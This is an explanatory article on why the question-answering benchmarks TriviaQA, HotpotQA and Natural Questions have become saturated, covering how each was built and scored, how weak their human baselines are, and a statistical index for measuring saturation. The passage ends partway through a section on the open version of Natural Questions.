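# Benchmark saturation and false security: why question-answering datasets stop measuring what their builders intended

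## What TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions were built to measure

A question-answering dataset is a large collection of questions, each paired with a reference answer that the builders accept as correct. Researchers use these datasets to train programs to answer questions and to compare the programs' performance. A dataset serves as a benchmark when its tasks and scoring rule stay fixed, so that everyone's results are comparable.

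TriviaQA (2017), HotpotQA (2018) and Natural Questions (2019) are widely used question-answering benchmarks. Their builders wanted to test whether machines could read documents, combine facts and answer questions that people really ask. Language models now score so high on these benchmarks, or so close to each other, that the scores barely separate the best models, a condition researchers call saturation. The datasets are still in use. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses TriviaQA and Natural Questions to check whether a change to a model makes it more or less factual. How much a high score means depends partly on what the builders meant to test and on how well their questions, documents and scoring rules fitted that purpose.

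All three datasets are in part reactions to an earlier one, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers (people paid to do small jobs online) to write up to five questions about a Wikipedia paragraph and highlight each answer in the text. They collected 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles, and split the articles at random into a training part (80%), a development part (10%) and a test part (10%). A model learns from the training part, its makers check their progress on the development part while they are still adjusting it, and the test part supplies the final score. Organisers often keep the test answers private, so, as Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) note in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, researchers who use TriviaQA and Natural Questions without the original documents usually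 report scores on the development part, which is public.

### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues also wrote the two scoring rules used for TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Both rules start by cleaning up the text, usually by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match (EM) then scores an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. One TriviaQA question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the reference answer is "The Guns of Navarone". The answer "guns of Navarone." scores 1 because the clean-up removes the differences, but "The Guns of Navarone, 1961" scores 0.

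F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the model's, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After the clean-up, the answer with the stray year has four words, three of which match the reference answer, so its precision is 3/4. It contains all three words of the reference answer, so its recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or about 0.86. If a question has several reference answers, both rules count only the best match. A model's overall score is its average over all the questions, usually written as a percentage.

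The score also depends on whether the model can consult documents. Roberts and colleagues call a test open-book if the model is given documents or can search for them, and closed-book if it gets only the question and must rely on what it learned in training. All three datasets started out open-book. Roberts and colleagues removed the documents that came with TriviaQA and Natural Questions in order to test memory instead of reading, and evaluators of language models have often done the same since. Scores can differ greatly between the two settings. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small language models called nanochat, reports that accuracy rose sharply for every model given a passage containing the answer, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

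### TriviaQA: questions written before anyone chose the documents

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote each question with the answering paragraph in view, so a question could easily echo the paragraph's wording. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, got round this by using questions that already existed. They collected question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, dropped the very short questions, and only then went looking for documents. For each question they ran a Bing search, excluded trivia sites, and kept the usable pages among the top ten results. They also pulled the Wikipedia articles on the people, places and things that the question mentioned. Finally they discarded every document in which the answer did not appear as a string of text. That left about 95,000 questions with six documents each on average, and the average document ran to almost 2,900 words. (For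 systems that do their own searching, Joshi and colleagues released a larger set of 110,000 questions without this last filter.)

Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA to test whether a system could combine information from several sentences in text worded differently from the question. For example, to answer who starred in and directed the 1993 film *A Bronx Tale*, a reader has to connect a sentence that names Robert De Niro with the next one, which attributes the film only to "the actor". In a sample of 100 questions with Wikipedia documents, they judged that 40% required more than one sentence to answer, compared with the 13.6% that Rajpurkar and colleagues had counted in SQuAD. For 69% of the sample, the evidence and the question had different sentence structures.

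TriviaQA's builders didn't check most of the documents by hand. They assumed that a document containing the answer string also answers the question, an approach called distant supervision. This assumption can fail when, for example, a question asks which film the Dodecanese campaign inspired. A page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film but never mentions the Dodecanese contains the answer string but no evidence that it is correct. When the builders checked a sample, the documents supported the answer for 79.7% of the questions in the Wikipedia version and 75.4% in the web version.

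TriviaQA reports results for three baselines, which are simple or existing systems used to show how hard a new dataset is. Picking a random entity from the supplied Wikipedia pages gave an exact-match score of about 13%. A classifier that ranked candidate answers scored 23%. BiDAF, a neural network that was among the best systems on SQuAD, scored 40%, compared with its 68% on SQuAD.

Joshi and colleagues were only partly right to take the drop as a sign that the dataset was hard in the way they intended. BiDAF could not handle long documents, so they had cut each one off after 800 words. Of the 100 BiDAF mistakes they examined, they attributed 15 to answers beyond the cutoff, 19 to documents with insufficient evidence, 18 to reasoning over several sentences, and 29 to paraphrase. A system could therefore improve a good deal on TriviaQA by handling longer text, without getting any better at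 connecting sentences.

### HotpotQA: two paragraphs and a hard test set

A year later, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) argued in *HotpotQA* that a system could still answer most TriviaQA questions by matching them against a few nearby sentences in a single paragraph. (This is compatible with the 40% above, because a question can need two sentences that are next to each other.) They wanted multi-hop questions, which need facts from two or more documents.

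To answer one HotpotQA question, a reader has to name the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. A paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood. Another, about the album *Return to Olympus*, connects Wood with the band Malfunkshun, which is the answer. Yang and colleagues call Wood the bridge entity, the link a reader has to find before the second paragraph is useful.

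The HotpotQA team found in pilot studies that crowdworkers couldn't write questions requiring two paragraphs if given just any pair. So the team extracted the hyperlinks from the opening paragraph of every English Wikipedia article and offered workers pairs of paragraphs in which one article linked to the other. They restricted the linked-to articles to a hand-picked set, because an article on a country, for example, attracts links from pages that have little else in common with it. About a quarter of the time, they instead offered two items from the same list and asked for a comparison, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant had played for more NBA teams. Workers also marked the sentences needed to reach the answer, which are called supporting facts.

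These marks let the team score a model's evidence along with its answer. For each question, the team multiplied the precision of the answer by the precision of the supporting facts, did the same for recall, and computed a joint F1 from the two products. A model that finds the right answer but points to the wrong sentences gets little or no credit. When the two correct paragraphs were mixed with eight others, the baseline got both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right on only 12% of the test questions.

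HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions, and the way Yang and colleagues divided them affected every later score. They first set aside 18,089 questions, mostly written by workers whose questions tended to need only one paragraph. They then used the rest to train and test a model based on the best designs of 2018. The 60% that the model answered correctly with high confidence went into the training data. The development set and two test sets, each with 7,405 questions, came entirely from the remaining questions. The team estimated that about 6% of the questions in these three sets still needed only one of the two paragraphs.

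So the test questions were selected because they were difficult for one kind of model at one moment. Yang and colleagues then reported a baseline that used the same kind of model. Its answer F1 was 59 in the distractor setting, where the model gets ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant, and 34 in the full-wiki setting, where it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. These low scores show that the questions were hard for systems of the day, but not how hard multi-hop questions are in general, because the questions that were easy for that kind of model had already been removed.

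On HotpotQA's development set, switching to the whole of Wikipedia barely affected comparison questions (F1 fell from 55 to 51) but lowered F1 on bridge questions from 59 to 30. Yang and colleagues explain that a comparison question usually names both of the things it is about, so a search finds both pages, while a bridge question leaves one out. Much of the difficulty in the full-wiki setting was therefore in finding the paragraphs to reason over.

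### Natural Questions: queries from people who wanted to know

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, regard the most basic division among question-answering datasets as the one between questions written to test someone else's knowledge and questions asked by people who want information they lack. Trivia writers and crowdworkers write the first kind, and they already know the answers. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from the second kind, using questions people typed into Google's search engine.

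Natural Questions started from Google queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short time. Its builders filtered out most of the queries that weren't questions and kept those for which Google returned a Wikipedia page in its top five results. About 50 annotators worked through the question-page pairs, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. They first decided whether the question was a sensible request for facts. If it was, they looked for a long answer, usually a paragraph or table that contained everything needed, and within it for a short answer, such as a name or a date, or a plain yes or no. Some questions, such as why Queen Elizabeth signed herself "Elizabeth R", have a long answer but no short one.

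The public release of Natural Questions has 307,373 training questions and 7,830 development questions, and the team held back another 7,842 for testing. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the questions, including 36% that also had a short or yes/no answer. The other 51% have no answer, either because the annotator rejected the question (14%) or because the page didn't contain a suitable answer (37%). Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept these because they considered deciding whether to answer a core part of the task. It is also realistic, since a search engine often returns a page on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) also had unanswerable questions, but crowdworkers had made them up, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues thought a system could spot them with little reasoning.

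In Natural Questions, five annotators worked on each development and test question. If at least two of them found an answer, the system has to return one that an annotator chose; otherwise it has to return nothing. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. F1 combines the two. HotpotQA's F1 uses the same formula but measures how many words the system's answer shares with the reference answer, so a Natural Questions F1 of 55 and a HotpotQA F1 of 59 are not on the same scale.

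The best baselines on the test set reached an F1 of 55 for long answers and 35 for short ones. Part of the difficulty was deciding when to give no answer. When the team ran one system only on questions that had both kinds of answer, and gave it that information, its F1 rose from 55 to 68 on long answers and from 31 to 40 on short ones. Evaluators who give a language model these questions without the page, and expect a short answer every time, don't test whether it can decide when to give no answer.

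The word "natural" also needs qualification because, as Rogers and colleagues point out, Google queries are in no way representative of all the questions a person asks in a day. People also tend not to type complicated questions into a search engine, because they don't expect it to answer them well. Natural Questions is therefore closer to real use than HotpotQA but requires less of the multi-step reasoning that HotpotQA's builders wanted to test.

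### Who the humans were

All three datasets' builders compared their baselines with a human score, and the size of the gap was their main evidence that the task was worth working on. The kind of human score differs greatly between the datasets.

| Dataset and measure | Best baseline | Human score | What the human score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia version, exact match | 40 | 79.7 | One annotator, told to abstain if the documents lacked the facts |
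| HotpotQA, distractor setting, answer F1 | 59 | 91.4 | The question's writer, scored against other crowdworkers |
| HotpotQA, "upper bound", answer F1 | 59 | 98.8 | The best-scoring crowdworker on each question |
| Natural Questions, long answer F1 | 55 | 73.4 or 87.2 | One annotator, or the pooled choice of 20 |
| Natural Questions, short answer F1 | 35 | 57.5 or 75.7 | One annotator, or the pooled choice of 20 |

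For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues gave one annotator 986 questions with their Wikipedia documents, and the instruction to answer only if the documents contained the necessary facts. The annotator was right on 79.6% of the questions, but the documents contained the answer for only 79.7% of them. The annotator therefore correctly answered almost every question that the documents could support, and lost the other fifth by following the instruction.

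The 80% is therefore close to useless as a measure of how well people read, because it mostly measures how often an automatic search found a good document. A model can beat it without reading better than a person, because the model can guess where the annotator abstained, and the answer string is always somewhere in the documents. A closed-book model doesn't need the documents if it learned the answer in training. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the annotator answered correctly, where the human score is 100% by construction and BiDAF scored 45%.

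For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions and had at least three more crowdworkers answer each. The "human" is the worker who wrote the question, scored against whichever of the new answers matched best. The human score of 91.4 therefore measures how well question writers and question answerers agree. *HotpotQA* also reports the baseline's F1, which was 69 on the same sample and 59 on the full test. The sample score is probably higher because each sampled question has several reference answers instead of one, which gives a model more chances to match. On the same sample, the gap between human and machine was about 22 points, not the 32 between 91.4 and 59.

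The "upper bound" of 98.8 is even more doubtful. The team scored each worker's answer against everyone else's and kept the highest score for each question, so a different worker could supply the score each time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues objected that the reference answers this selection produces are not typical of those in the real test, and that it was unclear whether anyone could reach the bound. They were discussing the supporting facts, on which workers agreed less, but the same reasoning applies to the answers. If they're right, a model scoring 90 may appear to have almost nine points left to gain when some of those points are unattainable.

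Natural Questions measured how much annotators disagree by having 25 people annotate the same sample of questions. One question was where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. The annotators gave 11 distinct answers, all correct, ranging from "lungs" to a full account of the valve and arteries on the way, and five of them decided that no short answer was adequate. On questions like this, a competent person scored against five others will often be marked wrong, which is why a single annotator gets an F1 of 57.5 on short answers.

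Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore built what they called a super-annotator, which returns the most popular answer among 20 people, or nothing if fewer than eight of them found one. It scored 75.7 on short answers and 87.2 on long ones, which they treated as the practical ceiling. They also pointed out that a model trained on many people's annotations can legitimately outscore any single annotator, because it learns which answer most people would give. This applies well beyond their dataset. A model with a short-answer F1 of 65 would beat their single-annotator score but fall well below the super-annotator's.

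Human scores also depend on who takes the test and under what conditions. SQuAD's builders recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes and paid $9 an hour. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) suspect that such low pay lowered human scores. They add that scoring one arbitrary worker against two others probably underestimates human performance. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) think that crowdworkers shouldn't be the only people to take the test, and that the builders should try their own questions first. For a 2020 contest on questions from Natural Questions, the organisers gave computer systems much stronger opponents than hurried crowdworkers by recruiting teams of trivia enthusiasts. According to *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), these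 teams could confer for thirty seconds in one phase and saw snippets from search results in another.

Joshi and colleagues did not expect a gap of this kind to last. They wrote in 2017 that the best models often reached "near-human performance levels within months or a year" of a dataset's release, which created a constant need for harder datasets. SQuAD's history roughly supports this. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks the best F1 score on SQuAD from August 2016 and shows it passing the human score of 91.2 in September 2018, 25 months later. On SQuAD 2.0, which added 50,000 unanswerable questions, models passed the human score in 10 months. The original SQuAD paper had put the human score on the first version at 86.8, which models would have passed even sooner.

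## What saturation is and how it is measured

Beating the human score does not by itself make a benchmark useless. If one model has an F1 of 92 on SQuAD and another has 96, both have passed the human score of 91.2, but the benchmark still shows which of them is better. It stops helping when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, base their definition of saturation on this. They call a benchmark saturated if it meets two conditions:

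1. The differences between the top models' scores are small enough to be due to chance.
2. The top scores are near the highest level the benchmark allows.

If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Suppose the five best models all score about 40% on a set of puzzles. The puzzles can't rank those models, but scores can still rise a lot, and a new kind of model may score clearly higher than the rest. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended this way.

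The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%, and usually nobody knows exactly what it is. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that wrong labels in the test data may make a perfect score impossible even for the best possible model. On Natural Questions, the pooled short answers of 20 annotators scored only 75.7, so a model that scores 74 there may be closer to the highest achievable score than a model that scores 90 on another benchmark.

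Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because many benchmarks have none, and existing scores, such as those for TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, were measured inconsistently.

A benchmark can be saturated even if the task isn't solved. The top scores may be close together because all the top models can do the task, or because the test is too small or too crude to detect the remaining differences. Akhtar and colleagues therefore regard saturation as neutral in itself. It is good news if the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that models have mastered the ability.

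### Flat curves

Ott and colleagues had earlier described saturation without giving a numerical test for it. They gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that collected such results, and followed the record score on each over time. They kept only the curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (some benchmarks have several metrics). They then sorted these by shape: 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a jump.

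On their account, a record can stop rising because existing methods can't do better, because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or because scores have reached the ceiling. Only the last is saturation, but the curve is flat in all three cases. The 241 late jumps show that it is risky to assume a flat curve has reached the ceiling.

The two teams also use "stagnation" a little differently. Ott and colleagues mean that the best score has stopped improving, while Akhtar and colleagues mean that several top models have similar scores at one moment. Top models can have similar scores every year while all of them improve, so a benchmark can be stagnant in the second sense but not the first.

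### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use the scores of the five best models on a public leaderboard to compute a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close those scores are to each other.

They first estimate how much of a score is luck. A model that gets 90% on one set of questions would get a slightly different score on another set of the same kind and size. If s is the score, written as a fraction, and n is the number of questions, the usual estimate of this variation is the standard error:

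SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Akhtar and colleagues replace n with an effective test size, n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the usual formula. They use 0.5, which gives the square root of n, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they worried that the usual formula would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and make them look unsaturated whatever their scores.

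They then divide the gap between the first and the fifth model by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α )

Finally, they convert R into the index:

index = exp(−R²)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e ≈ 2.718. If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

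For example, suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. With α = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is √((0.09 + 0.1056)/100), or about 0.044. R is then 0.02/0.044, or about 0.45, and the index is about 0.82, which is high. With α = 1, the divisor is 10,000 instead of 100, so the standard error is a tenth as large. R rises to about 4.5, and the index drops to roughly one billionth.

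With the same five models, the benchmark therefore counts as highly saturated under one value of α and not saturated at all under the other. The usual statistical test supports the second result. By convention, a gap is unlikely to be due to chance if it is wider than 1.96 standard errors, and this one is 4.5 standard errors wide. The evidence for a real gap is probably stronger still, because the formula assumes that the two scores vary independently, but both models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, so its effect on the gap partly cancels out.

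Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affect the index. Their rankings of 60 benchmarks at α = 0.5 and α = 1 had a correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean the same order), but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. Between α = 0.5 and α = 0, the correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% stayed in the same bin. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, the correlation was 0.92 and 48.3% stayed in the same bin. They take this as a sign that the index is stable, since the order barely changes and most benchmarks that move go to a neighbouring bin. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it does little to support labels such as "high" or counts of saturated benchmarks, because those depend on where the bins begin.

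The table below shows five benchmarks they use as examples. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives R with the usual standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 0.5 | R, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
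| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

On Math-500 and LiveBench, the gap between the first and fifth models is within 1.96 standard errors even by the usual formula, so the leading models are hard to tell apart. LiveCodeBench also has the label "high", but the gap between its first and fifth models is larger than chance would explain.

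With α = 0.5, R is below 1.96 for every benchmark in the table. Akhtar and colleagues use the same 1.96 threshold to define statistical similarity, so by their rule even the 11-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam would count as no difference. Yet they describe that benchmark as strongly discriminating, which is surely right. The index works better as a rough measure of how close the top scores are than as a test of whether two models differ.

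The index also doesn't measure the second condition, closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and the best model on a leaderboard always reaches that. LiveBench, which they describe as stagnated, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The same gap between scores even gives a slightly higher index near 50% than at higher scores, because the standard error is largest near 50%. On 10,000 questions, scores of 51% and 49% give an index of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for 90% and 88%. To tell saturation from stagnation, a reader needs to see the scores themselves and have some independent idea of how high they could go.

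### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions but not HotpotQA. They drew most candidates from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size and known problems, and how it was built.

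They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The count would be lower with the usual standard error, because every index falls as α rises. The finding is still good evidence that crowding at the top is common among the benchmarks developers report.

The study is less conclusive about the causes. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated (an index of at least 0.7), compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 in the newer group to 0.60 in the older one, but this trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, with saturation higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with larger test sets. The number of citations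 no longer had a significant effect after accounting for age.

They attribute the age effect to developers spending years optimising models against the same fixed target, which brings their scores closer together. This is plausible, but as they note, a snapshot of 60 benchmarks can't show it. The way they chose the benchmarks may also hide part of the effect, because a benchmark that saturated early and that developers had dropped by 2022 would be unlikely to appear in five later reports. The old benchmarks in the sample are therefore disproportionately the ones that developers still found worth reporting.

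The effect of test size in the regression comes at least partly from how Akhtar and colleagues built the index, because the formula includes n. If two benchmarks have identical top scores, the larger one has a smaller standard error, a larger R and therefore a lower index. Some of this effect is legitimate, since a larger test measures more finely. Repeating the regression with α set to 0, which removes test size from the formula, would show how much of the effect remains.

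Akhtar and colleagues claim that keeping test questions private doesn't protect a benchmark from saturation. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. (Another copy of the paper, on a co-author's website, counts eight and reaches the same conclusion.) Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the conventional 5% threshold, because 31 of the 60 benchmarks were unsaturated and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values themselves, as the study did, uses more of the information, but four benchmarks are still too few to show that privacy gives no protection.

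The 28 benchmarks in the sample with fixed answer options were about as saturated as the 31 that ask for free-form answers, and the two groups were of similar age. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions all let systems give answers in words instead of choosing from a list, but that format doesn't seem to have delayed their saturation. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

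Having experts write or select the questions was the only design choice that appeared to help. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, while crowdsourced ones were older and more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about this finding too, because age and method of construction are hard to separate in such a small sample.

### Scores on the three datasets

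Scores on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions are hard to compare across years because many evaluators have switched from open-book to closed-book tests and changed the scoring rule.

The scoring rule can matter even more. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) uses both exact match and a looser measure called Ex-Recall. For Ex-Recall, a second language model picks a single answer out of the response, and that answer counts as right if it contains a reference answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored 6.0% by exact match and 30.7% by Ex-Recall.

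Two other reports supply the remaining recent scores in the table. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) covers six small open models before and after training with CorVer, a method that rewards factual answers, using a body of text to check them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers three base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

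| Published | Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | Scoring rule and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | BiDAF | 40 | – | – | Exact match, Wikipedia documents supplied |
| 2018 | HotpotQA baseline | – | 59 | – | Answer F1, ten paragraphs supplied |
| 2019 | Best baseline in *Natural Questions* | – | – | 35 | Short-answer F1, Wikipedia page supplied |
| February 2026 | GPT-OSS-20B | 36.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | Exact match, closed-book |
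| February 2026 | GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 | 25.5 | 30.7 | Ex-Recall, closed-book |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2, told to think step by step | 91.5 | – | 58.1 | Ex-Recall, closed-book |
| May 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | – | 44.9 | Accuracy, closed-book |
| May 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B after CorVer | 81.5 | – | 53.1 | Accuracy, closed-book |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | 83.3 | – | – | Exact match, five examples in the prompt |
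| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 82.8 | – | – | Exact match, five examples in the prompt |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 85.6 | – | – | Exact match, five examples in the prompt |

TriviaQA fits the definition of saturation best. Strong models score about 83% to 92%, depending on the scoring rule, and do so without the documents that BiDAF used to reach 40%.

The three DeepSeek models score within 2.8 points of each other on TriviaQA, but range from 28.3% to 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a newer set of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores half a point below the older V3.2 on TriviaQA, but 2 to 7 points above it on SimpleQA Verified and two other tests of factual knowledge. On a test of 10,000 questions, half a point is about one standard error, so that difference could easily be chance. The 2.8-point gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro would be more than five standard errors, so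 TriviaQA can still show that V4-Pro knows more, but it greatly understates how much more.

GPT-5.2 reaches 91.5% on TriviaQA but only 58.1% on Natural Questions by the same measure, partly because the reference answers in Natural Questions are incomplete and strict grading rejects many good answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, reaches 53.1% on Natural Questions after CorVer, only five points behind the far more capable GPT-5.2. The two scoring rules differ, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. If it is close to five points, scores on Natural Questions are levelling off at a little over 50%. That could be stagnation, with room left for progress, or saturation under a low ceiling, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

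A large rise in exact match may not mean that a model knows more. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, rewarding it for correct answers, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Its Ex-Recall score rose less, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Much of the 27-point gain in exact match therefore seems to have come from giving answers in the form the scoring rule expects.

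The figures for HotpotQA don't establish saturation. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, gets 25.5% by Ex-Recall when answering from memory, which doesn't show how well the strongest models do when given the paragraphs.

Some developers are dropping TriviaQA. *DeepSeek-V4* lists it among its tests of world knowledge, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published later the same year, leaves it out and keeps SimpleQA Verified. Saturation can't be the whole reason for the changes, because the company also dropped FACTS Parametric, a knowledge test on which the three earlier models had scored between 27% and 63%.

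A benchmark is saturated only relative to the models being compared. TriviaQA, for example, is still useful to developers of small models. *Think Twice* (2026), an October report on the Metis-1.6 family of small models, uses it to compare open base models, whose scores range from 38% to 70%, far enough apart to rank them.

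## From a high score to a claim about ability

GPT-5.2's 91.5% on TriviaQA describes how it did on one set of trivia questions. Most people who read such a score want to know something broader, such as whether they can trust the model's answers to factual questions. To get from the score to that conclusion, they have to accept five premises:

1. The test as run is the test as designed. Evaluators have not dropped a part of it that the ability depends on.
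2. The questions are new to the model, which did not meet them, or reworded copies of them, in training.
3. Only the intended skill yields the right answer, so there are no shortcuts.
4. The grader rewards correct answers and only those.
5. The questions represent what the model will meet in use.

If all five are true, a high score is strong evidence of the ability. If one is false, the model may still have the ability, but the score is weaker evidence of it, and anyone who stays just as confident has a false sense of security. The error can go in either direction, since a model that has seen the questions before will probably score too high, while a grader that rejects good answers makes the score too low.

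These flaws matter more once a benchmark is saturated. If one model scores 40% and another 80%, a flaw that gives one of them three extra points doesn't change which scores higher, but if they score 91% and 92%, it can reverse their order.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied it to benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world. After walking through several odd rooms, including one for carrots, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds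 himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset can't represent "language understanding", just as the museum can't represent the world.

One of Raji and colleagues' main examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English-language tasks. Its builders informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down to eight or nine tasks, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. Raji and colleagues accept that a model with a high score can do all of those tasks, but they don't think this amounts to understanding language in general. Yet when Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

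Every test is finite, but people can still learn a lot from a well-chosen sample of tasks, such as a driving test. The museum comparison is therefore a little too broad as an objection to benchmarks. The stronger objection is that GLUE's builders didn't choose their tasks systematically, so it is unclear what the tasks are a sample of. Raji and colleagues still recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.

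Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how builders of newer benchmarks deal with construct validity. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts reviewed those. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions are too old to be included. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models. Exact match was used for at least part of the scoring in 81%.

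These percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The 53% is also a lenient count, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, in detail. They consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less sure about it as a test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. It can also change when evaluators later run the benchmark differently, as they have with all three of the question-answering datasets.

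### Natural Questions without the unanswerable questions

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, wanted to test whether a system could learn to find its own evidence instead of reading a page it was given, so they made an "open" version of Natural Questions. They discarded the Wikipedia pages, kept only the questions with short answers, and dropped answers longer than five tokens (roughly, words). They used the public development set as their test set, and 3,610 of its 7,830 questions remained after this filtering.

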